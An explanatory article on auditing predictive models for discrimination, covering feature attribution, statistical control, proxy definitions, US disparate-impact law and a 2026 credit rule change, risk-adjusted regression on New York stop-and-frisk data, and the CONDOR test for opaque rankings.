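# Auditing AI Models for Discrimination: Feature Attribution and Statistical Control

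## The two kinds of audit and what each one asks

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a scan. These models often give different results for different groups. For example, a lender's model may approve fewer women than men, or a court's risk scores may be higher for Black defendants than for white ones. A model can produce such a gap by relying on race or sex, or on something that stands in for them, but a gap also appears when the groups differ in something the decision ought to take into account. The gap alone therefore does not prove discrimination, and an audit is an attempt to tell these situations apart.

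A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that the law or an ethical rule forbids as a basis for certain decisions. A *predictor* is a model input or internal feature whose value changes the output. Some predictors are *justified*, meaning the model may use them because they are relevant to the decision's legitimate aim, as income is to whether a borrower will repay a loan.

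Auditors use two main methods. In *feature attribution*, they examine the model and assign each input or internal feature a share of the responsibility for the output. Shapley values, from game theory, are the best-known way to calculate these shares. In *statistical control*, they examine the decisions and compare members of different groups who are alike in chosen outside variables, such as debt, age or illness. If a gap remains, something other than those variables explains it.

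### A toy lender

A hypothetical bank has applicants from two groups of equal size, A and B. Its model has one input, debt. The model approves 90% of applicants with low debt and 30% of those with high debt, selected at random regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with low debt | 80% | 40% |
| Approved, among those with low debt | 90% | 90% |
| Approved, among those with high debt | 30% | 30% |
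| Approved overall | 78% | 54% |

The overall rates follow from the rows above them: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 for group A, and 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54 for group B. The gap is 24 points.

Both kinds of audit clear the bank of discrimination. The auditor who uses statistical control compares applicants with equal debt and finds no gap in approval rates between the groups. The auditor who uses feature attribution finds that the model does not use group membership and that debt accounts for the whole 24-point gap. Low debt raises an applicant's chance of approval by 60 percentage points and is 40 points more common in group A, and 60% of 40 is 24.

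In a second version of the example, the bank uses postcode instead of debt, and every number stays the same. It approves 90% of applicants from the north of the city and 30% from the south; 80% of group A and 40% of group B live in the north. This version also assumes that northerners and southerners in each group repay their loans equally often, so postcode does not help predict repayment. The auditors repeat their calculations and get the same figures. The gap at equal postcode is zero, and the model still does not use group as an input. But an auditor who compares applicants at equal repayment risk now finds approval rates of 78% for group A and 54% for group B, the full 24-point gap.

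So an auditor can't use either calculation to determine which predictors are justified. To distinguish the lender that uses debt from the one that uses postcode, the auditor has to know that postcode has no bearing on repayment and judge that, given the purpose of lending, a bank may consider repayment. Even comparing applicants at equal risk is difficult, because a bank sees repayment only from the people it lent to and has to estimate everyone else's risk.

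The audits do catch bias that doesn't show up in the raw approval rates. Suppose the bank goes back to using debt, but approves 70% of high-debt applicants in group B and still only 30% of those in group A. The overall approval rate is then 78% in both groups, but among high-debt applicants there is a 40-point gap in favor of group B. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns of a subtler case, in which a model favors a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, and the two biases cancel out in the totals.

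### Paths from group to decision

Auditors often draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to work out how a group comes to fare worse. If A and B are religious communities, an arrow straight from "religion" to "decision" is a *direct path*, which means the model takes religion as an input and uses it.

Suppose next that local employers pay members of group B less, and that those members borrow more as a result. This adds a *mediated path*, a chain of arrows from religion to wages, from wages to debt and from debt to the decision. Wages and debt are *mediators*, variables through which a protected attribute affects a decision.

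The last variable, parents' religion, goes at the top of the diagram. Parents passed their religion on to their children and settled near their place of worship, in a district where the children still live. Arrows therefore run from parents' religion to the applicant's religion and to postcode, and another runs from postcode to the decision. No arrow runs from the applicant's religion to postcode, because an applicant who converted would keep the same address. The two are *merely associated*, through their common cause, parents' religion.

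Parents' religion is a *confounder* here, a variable related to both the protected attribute and the decision, which can create a gap between groups or hide one. The year of application could also be a confounder. If members of group B had applied mostly in a year when the bank was approving more loans for everyone, a real bias against them might not show in the totals.

In the diagram, an auditor who compares applicants at equal debt closes the path that runs through wages. This control is sensible for testing whether the bank adds a bias of its own, but it is a mistake if the worry is that employers' bias hurts members of group B twice, first in their wages and again at the bank. Statisticians call the resulting error included-variable bias.

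The result of an audit can also depend on how the auditor holds a variable equal. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes conditioning from intervening. An auditor conditions on low debt by selecting applicants who already have it, and intervenes by setting an applicant's debt to low and leaving everything else unchanged. Statistical control is conditioning, while much of feature attribution is intervening on inputs. The two give the same answer for the toy lender because debt is the model's only input, so both methods fix everything the model uses. With several inputs, the answers can differ. Applicants with low debt also tend to have higher incomes, so selecting them changes the mix of incomes, while editing the debt field does not.

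Different ways of intervening on the same variable can also give different results. In one of Tschantz's examples, a model adds two inputs, and in the population any rise in the first causes an equal fall in the second. Editing only the first input changes the model's output, but changing that variable in the world would not, because the second would change to offset it. The opposite happens when a model uses only wages and education determines wages. Editing an education field doesn't change the output, but changing a person's education would, because their wages would change.

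### Proxies and permitted use

A *proxy* is a predictor that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Postcode fits this definition because, in the toy city, two thirds of northerners belong to group A, compared with a quarter of southerners. The problem is that debt fits equally well, since all the numbers are the same.

Writers on the subject have therefore looked for more than association, and Tschantz sorts their definitions by the relations they require. Capacity is how well the predictor reveals the protected attribute, and use means that the predictor influences the model. A definition can also require that the model does not use the attribute itself, or that the decisions are associated with the attribute. The debt lender and the postcode lender meet all four conditions to the same degree.

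Kilbertus and colleagues, whose definition Tschantz discusses, count a variable as a proxy only if it lies downstream of the protected attribute in the causal diagram and people choose to label it a proxy. In the diagram above, this oddly makes debt a candidate, because it lies downstream of religion, but excludes postcode, which comes from the parents. Tschantz objects with a case from Walmart, in which an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs might ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Most people would call that question a proxy, even though willingness and low costs don't cause each other and both result from good health.

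For Prince and Schwarcz, proxy discrimination occurs when a predictor helps the decision-maker because of its association with the protected attribute. This definition does separate the two lenders. Debt helps the bank because indebted people default more. Postcode, as described so far, does not help to predict repayment, so we would not expect an algorithm trained on accurate repayment records to use it. Somebody must have put it in the model, perhaps to keep group B out, or trained the model on something other than repayment, such as the decisions of past loan officers.

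Discrimination that nobody intends is the harder case. Suppose 90% of group A and 80% of group B repay, wherever they live. Across the whole city, 86.7% of northerners and 82.5% of southerners now repay, so postcode appears to predict repayment, and a standard algorithm without data on group membership will use it. But within each group, northerners and southerners repay at the same rate. The link between proxy and outcome therefore disappears once the auditor controls for the protected attribute, which is the statistical mark of what Prince and Schwarcz call unintentional proxy discrimination.

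One can turn this into a test by training the model twice, with and without the protected attribute as an input, and checking whether the weight on the suspected proxy falls when the attribute is available. Tschantz points out that the test is fragile. If two inputs carry the same information, ridge regression splits the weight evenly between them, so each looks like a proxy for the other, while lasso regression may drop either one more or less arbitrarily. Tschantz doubts that a single definition exists. A strict one would be artificially narrow, and a loose one would rule out almost all classification, because so many variables are at least weakly associated with race or sex.

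Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, ask instead what a bank may use. They imagine a regulator who keeps a list of "allowed variables," their name for justified predictors. Salary may be on the list even though it correlates with gender, if the bank can show a business necessity for using it. The system is fair if changing the protected attributes while holding the allowed inputs fixed never changes the decision. Let *d* be an applicant's data, *d′* the same data with different protected attributes, and *f* the rule that turns data into model inputs. For each applicant, not just on average, the decision on *f(d)* must equal the decision on *f(d′)* after the regulator resets the allowed inputs in *f(d′)* to their values in *f(d)*.

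Whether a system counts as fair depends on which variables are on the list. In one of their examples, every woman has a low salary and every man a high one, and the bank approves anyone who asks for a small loan or earns a high salary. A woman who asks for a large loan is refused, but she would be approved if her gender, and her salary with it, were changed. The system is therefore unfair unless salary is on the list, in which case gender affects the decision only through a permitted route.

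Less obviously, adding a variable to the permitted list can also turn a fair system into an unfair one. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, and that women have low salaries and low impulsivity while men have high salaries and high impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, so gender makes no difference. If salary is then added to the list, the regulator holds a woman's salary at low and switches her gender. Her impulsivity score rises, and the bank turns her down. The effects of gender through salary and impulsivity had offset each other, and holding salary fixed leaves only the effect through impulsivity.

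Switching the attribute is not enough by itself, because proxies can reach the model as separate data. Chockler and Halpern give the case of a bank that learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Changing the entry for religion leaves the old posts where they were, and the decision does not move. They therefore add a condition on the inputs that are not on the list: these must reveal nothing about the protected attributes beyond what the allowed inputs already reveal. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant belongs to a certain protected group, judged from the allowed inputs alone, and let *q* be the same probability when the regulator looks at the disallowed inputs as well. The condition is

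|*p* − *q*| / *s* < ε,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the protected attribute and the regulator sets the threshold ε. The condition covers combinations because harmless-looking inputs can be revealing together. Pet ownership might be equally common among men and women and still help to identify gender if it goes with high salaries among men only.

In the toy city, half of all applicants belong to group A, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Learning that an applicant lives in the north raises the probability that they belong to group A from 1/2 to 2/3, a third of a standard deviation. Learning that they live in the south lowers it to 1/4, half a standard deviation. Both changes exceed the threshold of 0.1, so the postcode lender fails. The debt lender would fail by the same margin unless debt is on the list of allowed inputs, in which case there is no disallowed input left to check.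 Chockler and Halpern give the example of a state government that prefers graduates of prestigious universities because such graduates have done well in the job before, and therefore turns away more Black applicants. They think the regulator, ethicists and society at large should decide whether university rank belongs on the list, and that the question is likely to lead to lawsuits.

### Treatment and impact

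American law has two concepts of discrimination that match these concerns fairly well. *Disparate treatment* means using the protected attribute, as when a lender turns people down because of their race or picks a stand-in for race in order to do so. *Disparate impact* requires no such intention. It covers a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on a protected group and is, in the Supreme Court's words, "otherwise unjustified by a legitimate rationale." Both the debt lender and the postcode lender have a 24-point impact, but only the debt lender has a justification for it. The postcode lender has also committed disparate treatment if it chose postcode to keep group B out, though no calculation on the model or its decisions can establish that motive. Even a justified practice may be open to challenge if there is a less discriminatory alternative, such as another model that serves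 the same purpose with a smaller gap. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) traces this requirement to US anti-discrimination law.

How much justification a business needs is disputed. Tschantz notes that "business necessity" has come to include almost anything that furthers a company's goals, so an employer can defend a model that uses many proxies by pointing to its accuracy. Westreich and Grimmelmann, whom Tschantz cites, would require the employer to explain why the model is not merely using some factors as a proxy for race, and would presume that it is if the employer gave no explanation.

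Which idea applies depends on the statute, and for credit the answer changed in 2026. The Supreme Court has accepted impact claims in employment, beginning with its 1971 Griggs ruling, and in housing. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, allows them. The Act's regulations had recognized an "effects test" since 1977, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is in charge of those regulations, removed it in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) rests mainly on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits and, as the agency reads it, does not mention effects. Opponents cite the law's purpose and history, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. A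 neutral criterion that a lender adopts as a proxy for a protected trait still counts as intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

The rule took effect in July, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over it in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders want a federal court to strike down because, they say, it pushes them toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). An unintended postcode effect may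 therefore be lawful under one statute and unlawful under another, even if the audit numbers are identical.

### What the auditor can see

Statistical control requires records of who applied, what the bank decided, which group each applicant belongs to, and the values of the control variables. The auditor doesn't need access to the model. For feature attribution, the auditor usually needs *black-box* access, which means being able to submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. *White-box* access includes the model's internals, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and logs. Outside researchers can mostly only query the model, while a company's own staff may see everything, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes.

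Chockler and Halpern describe a regulator whose audit falls between the two kinds. She can query the bank's model, and the bank must also tell her which inputs it uses and how it computes them. They use an example to show why she needs to know how the inputs are computed. A bank has permission to use salary, and when it converts salaries into an internal currency, it sets the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The permitted variable now encodes gender, and a regulator who saw only a list of inputs would have no reason to object.

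A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers passed between layers are the network's activations, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes as its intermediate computations. An auditor with white-box access can search the activations for patterns that correspond to something a person can name, such as an applicant's gender, and change the activations while the model runs to see whether the decision changes.

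Auditors have the strongest reason to examine a model's internals when the protected attribute is not a separate input field. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) contrasts a rule that job applicants must hold a PhD with a rule that gender must not matter. An auditor can check the PhD rule by trying every level of education. The gender rule is harder to check because a model can infer gender from many small cues, and a handful of edited applications may miss the cues that affect its decision.

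Access to a model's internals helps little in measuring a gap, though. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with a wide range of gaps between two groups, and then trained a separate network to estimate each gap from a sample of queries. Increasing the number of queries, from as few as 4 up to 100, cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the estimating network was reasonably large. Adding the classifier's raw scores and hidden layers cut it by 1 to 3. A gap is the difference between two average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and the main limit is how many outputs the auditor has. The standard error of the toy lender's 24-point gap is about 9 points with 50 applicants from each group and under 1 point with 5,000 from each. These were raw gaps, however,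 and to measure the gap between applicants with equal debt, an auditor also needs to know each applicant's debt.

All this assumes that the company answers queries honestly. In a further experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the decision and look plausible. A detector given only the decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Its performance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.08 on average when it was also given the model's raw score, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by 0.05 with the layer closest to the input. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the size of these gains may not carry over to large models. But the failure at the lowest level of access would, because a yes or no doesn't reveal which application produced it.

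## Choosing what to control for: police searches and opaque rankings

An auditor who uses statistical control has to choose which variables to hold equal, and that choice can completely change the result, as it does with records of police stops in New York. Officers made the decisions in those stops, but an auditor could run the same calculation on a model's decisions.

### Stops and frisks in New York

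American police may stop and question a pedestrian if they have reasonable suspicion of criminal activity. If they also believe the person is armed, they may frisk them by patting down their outer clothing. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal court ruled that the New York Police Department (NYPD) had used these powers unconstitutionally, because officers often made stops without reasonable suspicion and the city had a policy of "indirect racial profiling," in which police targeted racial groups based on local data about crime suspects. According to the NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2021), the court counted 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Of the people stopped, 52% were Black and 31% Hispanic.

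Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, analyzed 2.2 million stops from 2008 to 2011, looking at how officers decided whether to frisk the person they had stopped. This decision suits an audit because it has one clear purpose, the officer's safety, and a recorded result, whether the officer found a weapon. Officers had to fill in a standard form for every stop, recording the time and place, the person's age, sex and race, the suspected crime, and reasons such as "furtive movements" or "suspicious bulge."

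Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. The study mostly reports such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of being frisked were 57 to 43 for Black pedestrians and 44 to 56 for white pedestrians, so the odds were about 1.7 times as high for Black pedestrians. The ratio for Hispanic pedestrians was about the same.

### Too few controls and too many

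To find out whether officers had better reasons to frisk the Black and Hispanic people they stopped, researchers usually run a regression, which estimates the chance of a frisk from a person's group and other recorded variables. The coefficient on the group measures the gap between people who are alike in those other variables. Researchers have published hundreds of such studies on lending, employment, education, medicine and policing, and ProPublica used a regression in its 2016 criticism of COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Statisticians call a regression that controls for everything on record a "kitchen sink" regression. In the New York data, such a regression lowers the odds ratio from 1.7 to about 1.2.

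Auditors include so many variables to avoid *omitted-variable bias*, the error that arises when a relevant variable is missing from the controls. Suppose loan officers look at payment history, which differs by race, but the auditor has no record of it. The regression will attribute the effect of payment history to race and show discrimination where there may be none. The bias can also hide real discrimination if the group that the lender treats worse has better payment histories. Jung and colleagues think some omitted-variable bias is nearly unavoidable because no auditor can measure everything that is relevant to a decision.

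But an auditor can also go wrong by adding a variable. Suppose an employer prefers men, and the auditor compares only applicants with equally deep voices. Pitch tracks gender so closely that this comparison leaves little difference between men and women to measure, and the estimated bias shrinks. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this problem *included-variable bias*. It arises when an auditor controls for a variable that is itself an unjustified source of the gap.

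Ayres illustrated the problem with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established disparate impact. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. Ayres imagines a regression that tests for a racial gap in the company's hiring and controls for whether each applicant has a diploma. The gap would probably shrink, but this would be no defense, because the lawsuit was about whether the company could use the diploma at all.

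Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues turn the case into a small mathematical model in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a supplement to a newer version of the study. Half of the employees are Black and half are white, half have a diploma, and the correlation between being Black and having a diploma is ρ. Each employee's experience, *E*, is the share of colleagues who have worked there for less time, and it is unrelated to race or to having a diploma. The company promotes only people with diplomas, each with probability *E*. Regressing promotion on experience, diploma and race gives a race coefficient of zero, while regressing it on experience and race alone gives ρ/2.

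If ρ is −0.4, for example, 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have a diploma. Average experience is 0.5, so the company promotes 15% of Black employees and 35% of white employees. The gap is 20 percentage points, or half of 0.4. Both regressions are calculated correctly. The zero is correct as a test of disparate treatment, since the company ignored race, and the 20 points are the disparate impact of a requirement that the Court considered unjustified.

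Included-variable bias can also hide deliberate discrimination. In redlining, lenders refused mortgages to people from minority neighborhoods. An auditor who compares Black and white applicants from the same neighborhood finds no gap, because the lenders turned down everyone who lived there. The auditor has controlled for the variable that the lenders used to discriminate.

Leaving out every variable that looks like a proxy for race can bring back omitted-variable bias, because a variable such as zip code may carry legitimate information as well as information about race. As a compromise, Ayres suggested keeping the variable but capping its coefficient at a level that can be justified. Jung and colleagues object that such a cap is hard to work out and hard to defend. A variable can also cause problems without looking like a proxy. In their kitchen-sink regression on the New York forms, the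 researchers left out hair and eye color as obvious stand-ins for race but kept "furtive movements", which turned out to be correlated with race and a poor predictor of whether someone had a weapon.

### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that avoids the choice of controls by looking at how decisions turn out. If a bank's minority borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers do, the bank has presumably held minority applicants to a higher standard. The logic is reversed for police stops, because a stop is a burden. Jung and colleagues estimate that, among the pedestrians police stopped, 2.7% of white people, 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people were carrying a weapon. By Becker's reasoning, officers needed less evidence to stop Black and Hispanic people.

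Jung and colleagues call this only weak evidence, however, and use a hypothetical bank to explain why. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank can tell the types apart and lends to anyone whose chance is at least 90%. White borrowers repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%. The outcome test therefore suggests that the bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard, although it applies the same 90% threshold to everyone.

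Suppose instead that the bank has a double standard, and requires a 90% chance of repayment from white applicants and a 97% chance from Black applicants. It makes the same loans as before and gets the same repayments, so no test that uses only repayment rates could distinguish the two banks. A double standard is a difference in cutoffs, but average repayment also depends on how far above the cutoff the approved applicants are. Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

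This problem probably misled researchers in at least one real case. Simoiu and colleagues, whose work Jung and colleagues discuss, found signs of it in data on policing in North Carolina. Their solution, the threshold test, estimates each group's cutoff and distribution of risk at the same time. The data alone do not determine the answer, so it depends partly on the statistical model's assumptions. The test also takes considerable expertise to run.

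Auditors can also combine the outcome test with a benchmark test, which compares how often decision makers choose people from each group, usually within a pool of qualified candidates. (Choosing who belongs in the pool is much like choosing the controls in a regression.) In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) note that each test can indicate discrimination where there is none, but prove that when the two agree, they are right, given an assumption about how risk is distributed in each group. Without such an assumption, both tests can be wrong about the hypothetical bank. If 60% of white applicants have the 95% chance of repaying and only 30% of Black applicants have the 99% chance, the bank approves twice as large a share of white applicants, and its Black borrowers still repay more often. Both tests then point to discrimination, even though the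 bank uses one cutoff for everyone.

### Comparing people at equal risk

Jung and colleagues propose *risk-adjusted regression*, which controls only for what could justify the decision. For a frisk, that is the chance that the person has a weapon. The method has three steps.

The auditor begins by estimating this chance for each person from everything on record. In symbols, the risk is

μ = Pr(a frisk would find a weapon | group, all other recorded facts).

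Jung and colleagues trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009, using a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They then applied it to the 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011, including those without a frisk.

The recorded facts include race and its proxies because leaving out such traits can make risk estimates less accurate. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model of reoffending that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. An auditor who relied on it could mismeasure the disparity between the sexes. In the New York data, the newer version of the study gets nearly the same risk estimates with or without race.

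In the second step, the auditor runs a regression of the decision on group and estimated risk, and on nothing else:

logit Pr(frisk) = θ<sub>group</sub> + *g*(μ).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The term θ is the difference in the log-odds of a frisk between a given group and white pedestrians with the same risk, so it is zero for white pedestrians. The function *g* describes how the chance of a frisk rises with risk. Jung and colleagues tried a straight line, a smooth curve, and a separate level for each tenth of the risk distribution, and got similar results with all three.

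A variable now affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts weapons. "Furtive movements" makes little difference to μ, so adjusting for μ does little to excuse an officer who frisks people because of it. In effect, the method caps each coefficient as Ayres wanted, using the data to set the cap. It also avoids the main flaw of the outcome test, because it compares people at the same level of risk instead of averaging over groups with different distributions of risk.

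The third step tests how far errors in the risk estimates could change the result. Before that, here are the estimates themselves, from the 2019 version of the study:

| What the comparison holds equal | Odds of a frisk, Black pedestrians relative to white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic pedestrians relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded variables | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
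| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for risk makes the gap larger than with no controls, because the white pedestrians in the data were the most likely to be armed. Officers who based their frisks on risk would have frisked them most often. The newer version of the study measures the gaps in percentage points with a simpler, linear regression. It also finds that officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians substantially more often than white pedestrians of similar risk.

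To check whether the method recovers a disparity of known size, Jung and colleagues created 10 million artificial stops based on the real ones. In these stops, the chance of a frisk depended on the circumstances and not on race. But the circumstances that led to frisks often did not predict weapons, so at equal risk the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The researchers then ran both regressions on a sample of 100,000 stops. The kitchen-sink regression found similar frisk rates for all three groups, while risk-adjusted regression came close to the true ratios.

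The kitchen-sink result was right about disparate treatment, since nobody in the artificial world used race, but it could not detect disparate impact. The real officers' ratio of 1.2 is some evidence that race itself influenced them, although a court would normally want documents or testimony as well. The ratio of 2 is evidence that the frisks burdened Black and Hispanic pedestrians in a way that the risk of weapons does not justify.

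### Is risk the only justification?

All this assumes that only risk can justify a frisk. A police department might reply that frisking low-risk people deters crime in dangerous neighborhoods, or that taking a weapon from someone matters more near a school than elsewhere. The auditor can add such factors to the regression alongside risk. When Jung and colleagues added the police precinct and the type of location, such as public housing or the subway, the ratio for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6, and the ratio for Black pedestrians hardly changed. But each added factor can bring back included-variable bias, because the auditor is again controlling for something that may be only partly justified.

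A single ratio can also hide differences within a group. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white ones at every level of risk. But they frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black ones among low-risk people, and Black pedestrians more often than Hispanic ones among high-risk people. Whether Black or Hispanic pedestrians fared worse depends on how much weight the auditor gives to each level of risk, and Jung and colleagues know of no legal rule that settles the question.

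Officers also responded little to risk when deciding whom to frisk. They frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people, and the highest-risk people had only about a 10% chance of carrying a weapon. A better-targeted policy could therefore have spared many people while still finding most of the weapons. In *Precinct or prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) calculated that officers could have done this by making only the 6% of stops most likely to turn up a weapon, which would also have reduced the racial disparities in who got stopped. This finding is relevant to a different part of the law, the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Grossman (2024) addresses both questions for 1.5 million stops in California by comparing risk-adjusted disparities with those under an optimized policy.

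### When the risk estimates are wrong

Risk-adjusted regression replaces the choice of controls with an estimate of risk, but that estimate has weaknesses too. An auditor can see whether a person had a weapon only if an officer frisked them. For everyone else, Jung and colleagues have to assume that people with the same recorded facts were equally likely to be armed whether or not they were frisked. This assumption fails if officers noticed something they did not write down.

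Suppose officers frisk half of a group of people whose forms look identical, and 2% of those frisks turn up a weapon. Suppose also that half of the group gave a suspicious answer, which no form records, and that those who did had triple the odds of being frisked and triple the odds of being armed. Officers then frisked 63% of those who gave a suspicious answer and 37% of those who did not. About 1.5% of the people who were not frisked had a weapon, but the risk model estimates 2%. If errors like this are larger for one racial group than for another, they distort the measured gap.

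The third step of the method uses this kind of calculation in reverse. The auditor imagines a hidden yes-or-no factor and guesses how common it is in each group and how much it raises the odds of a frisk and the odds of a weapon. Only one set of frisk rates and weapon rates, with and without the factor, fits both the guesses and the observed totals. The auditor uses these rates to correct the risk estimates, then reruns the regression. Doing this for many sets of guesses gives a range of possible disparities.

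The width of the range depends on how strong a hidden factor the auditor allows for. To find a reasonable limit, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 variables from their artificial stops that described why the officer made the stop, such as "fits description" and "changing direction at sight of officer." Assuming that a hidden factor could at most triple both odds gave a range wide enough to include the true disparities. With the same limit, they still found in the real data that officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians of equal risk.

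Deleting the 20 variables changed the estimates very little. A hidden factor has to be common and related to weapons, frisks and race to make much difference to the estimates. "Furtive movements" has little to do with weapons, and a suspicious object predicts them but is rare.

The newer version of the study replaces the three guesses with a single quantity, ε, the average size of the error in the estimated risks. An algorithm searches for the largest and smallest disparities possible with an average error of at most ε. In a simulation with severe confounding, the error was about 0.7 percentage points, which is large when only 1.7% of people carry a weapon. The supplement applies this figure to precincts grouped by the share of stops that involved non-white people. Where that share was above 97%, there were few white pedestrians for comparison, and an error of 0.7 points could mean that the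 true disparity ran in the opposite direction or was about ten times as large as the estimate. The citywide finding is more robust than those for these neighborhoods.

Both sensitivity analyses assume that the frisk results are correct, and the newer one requires the average risk of the people frisked in each group to match the data. Suppose officers searched Black pedestrians carelessly and missed half of their weapons. The true average risk for Black pedestrians would then be about 3% rather than 1.5%, slightly higher than for white pedestrians, and the estimate would overstate the risk-adjusted gap. If officers missed more weapons on white pedestrians, the true gap would be larger than the estimate.

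The problem is more serious when the recorded outcome depends on someone's judgment than when it is a physical fact, such as whether an officer finds a weapon. Models of future crime usually learn from arrests, and if police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the records will overstate that group's risk. A court that treats that group more harshly will then appear to be responding to risk. An auditor who compares people at equal recorded risk would find nothing wrong, even with a larger sample.

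### Auditing a ranking from the outside

For many decisions there is no outcome to learn from, or the auditor cannot get it. When an employer ranks applicants or a university ranks candidates, an outsider may see only the resulting order and some facts about the people in it. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) introduces CONDOR, a method for auditing such rankings when the auditor cannot query the system that made them. It uses each person's position *R*, protected attributes *Z*, and task features *X*, which are the facts the auditor accepts as relevant to the decision.

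The method tests the null hypothesis

*Z* ⊥ *R* | *X*,

which means that *Z* and *R* are independent given *X*. If it is true, then once we know a person's task features, learning their race or sex tells us nothing more about their position. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. It is the same question that a kitchen-sink regression addresses, but CONDOR does not assume that the variables are related in straight lines.

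For every pair of people, the auditor computes how similar the two are in their task features, protected attributes and positions. For numerical data, a common measure of similarity is exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between the two people's values and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two people with identical values score 1, and very different people score close to 0. These scores form three square tables, *K<sub>X</sub>*, *K<sub>Z</sub>* and *K<sub>R</sub>*, with one row and one column for each person.

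Next, the auditor removes the part of *K<sub>Z</sub>* and *K<sub>R</sub>* that the task features explain, by multiplying each of them on both sides by

*M* = *I* − *K<sub>X</sub>*(*K<sub>X</sub>* + *n*ε*I*)<sup>−1</sup>.

Here *n* is the number of people, *I* is the identity matrix, and ε is a small constant, normally 0.001, that keeps the calculation stable. This ε is unrelated to the one in the police study. The multiplication works like subtracting the predictions of a regression that can fit curves and interactions between features.

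The auditor then converts what remains into distances and calculates their *distance correlation*, which ranges from 0 to 1. It is high if pairs of people who differ in the unexplained part of their protected attributes also tend to differ in the unexplained part of their positions. Ferrara and colleagues prove that it approaches 0 in large samples when the null hypothesis is true, and that it grows in proportion to the direct influence of the protected attributes when that influence is small.

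The score also depends on the size and spread of the dataset, so a score of 0.1 may be unusually high in one audit and ordinary in another. To judge a score, the auditor fits a model that predicts the protected attributes from the task features and uses it to generate 1,000 sets of fictitious attributes. These have the same relation to the task features as the real ones but no further connection to the ranking. The *p*-value is the share of fictitious sets that score at least as high as the real data, and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis if it is 0.05 or less. The test's error rate is exact only if the model of the protected attributes is correct.

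### Four verdicts

Ferrara and colleagues combine this test with a simpler one, which checks whether positions are related to the protected attributes before the auditor controls for anything. The two tests together give four possible results:

| | No link at equal task features | A link at equal task features |
|---|---|---|
| **No link overall** | No influence | Causally impossible |
| **A link overall** | Indirect influence, through the task features | Direct influence |

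These causal labels depend on strong assumptions. The system must use the task features and may also use the protected attributes, but nothing else. The ranking must not affect the task features. Nothing may cause the protected attributes, so they cannot share a common cause with the features or the ranking. This last assumption is often reasonable for race or sex, but less so for religion. In the earlier example, an applicant's religion and postcode both come from the parents, so a ranking by postcode would show "indirect influence" even though the applicant's own religion had influenced nothing.

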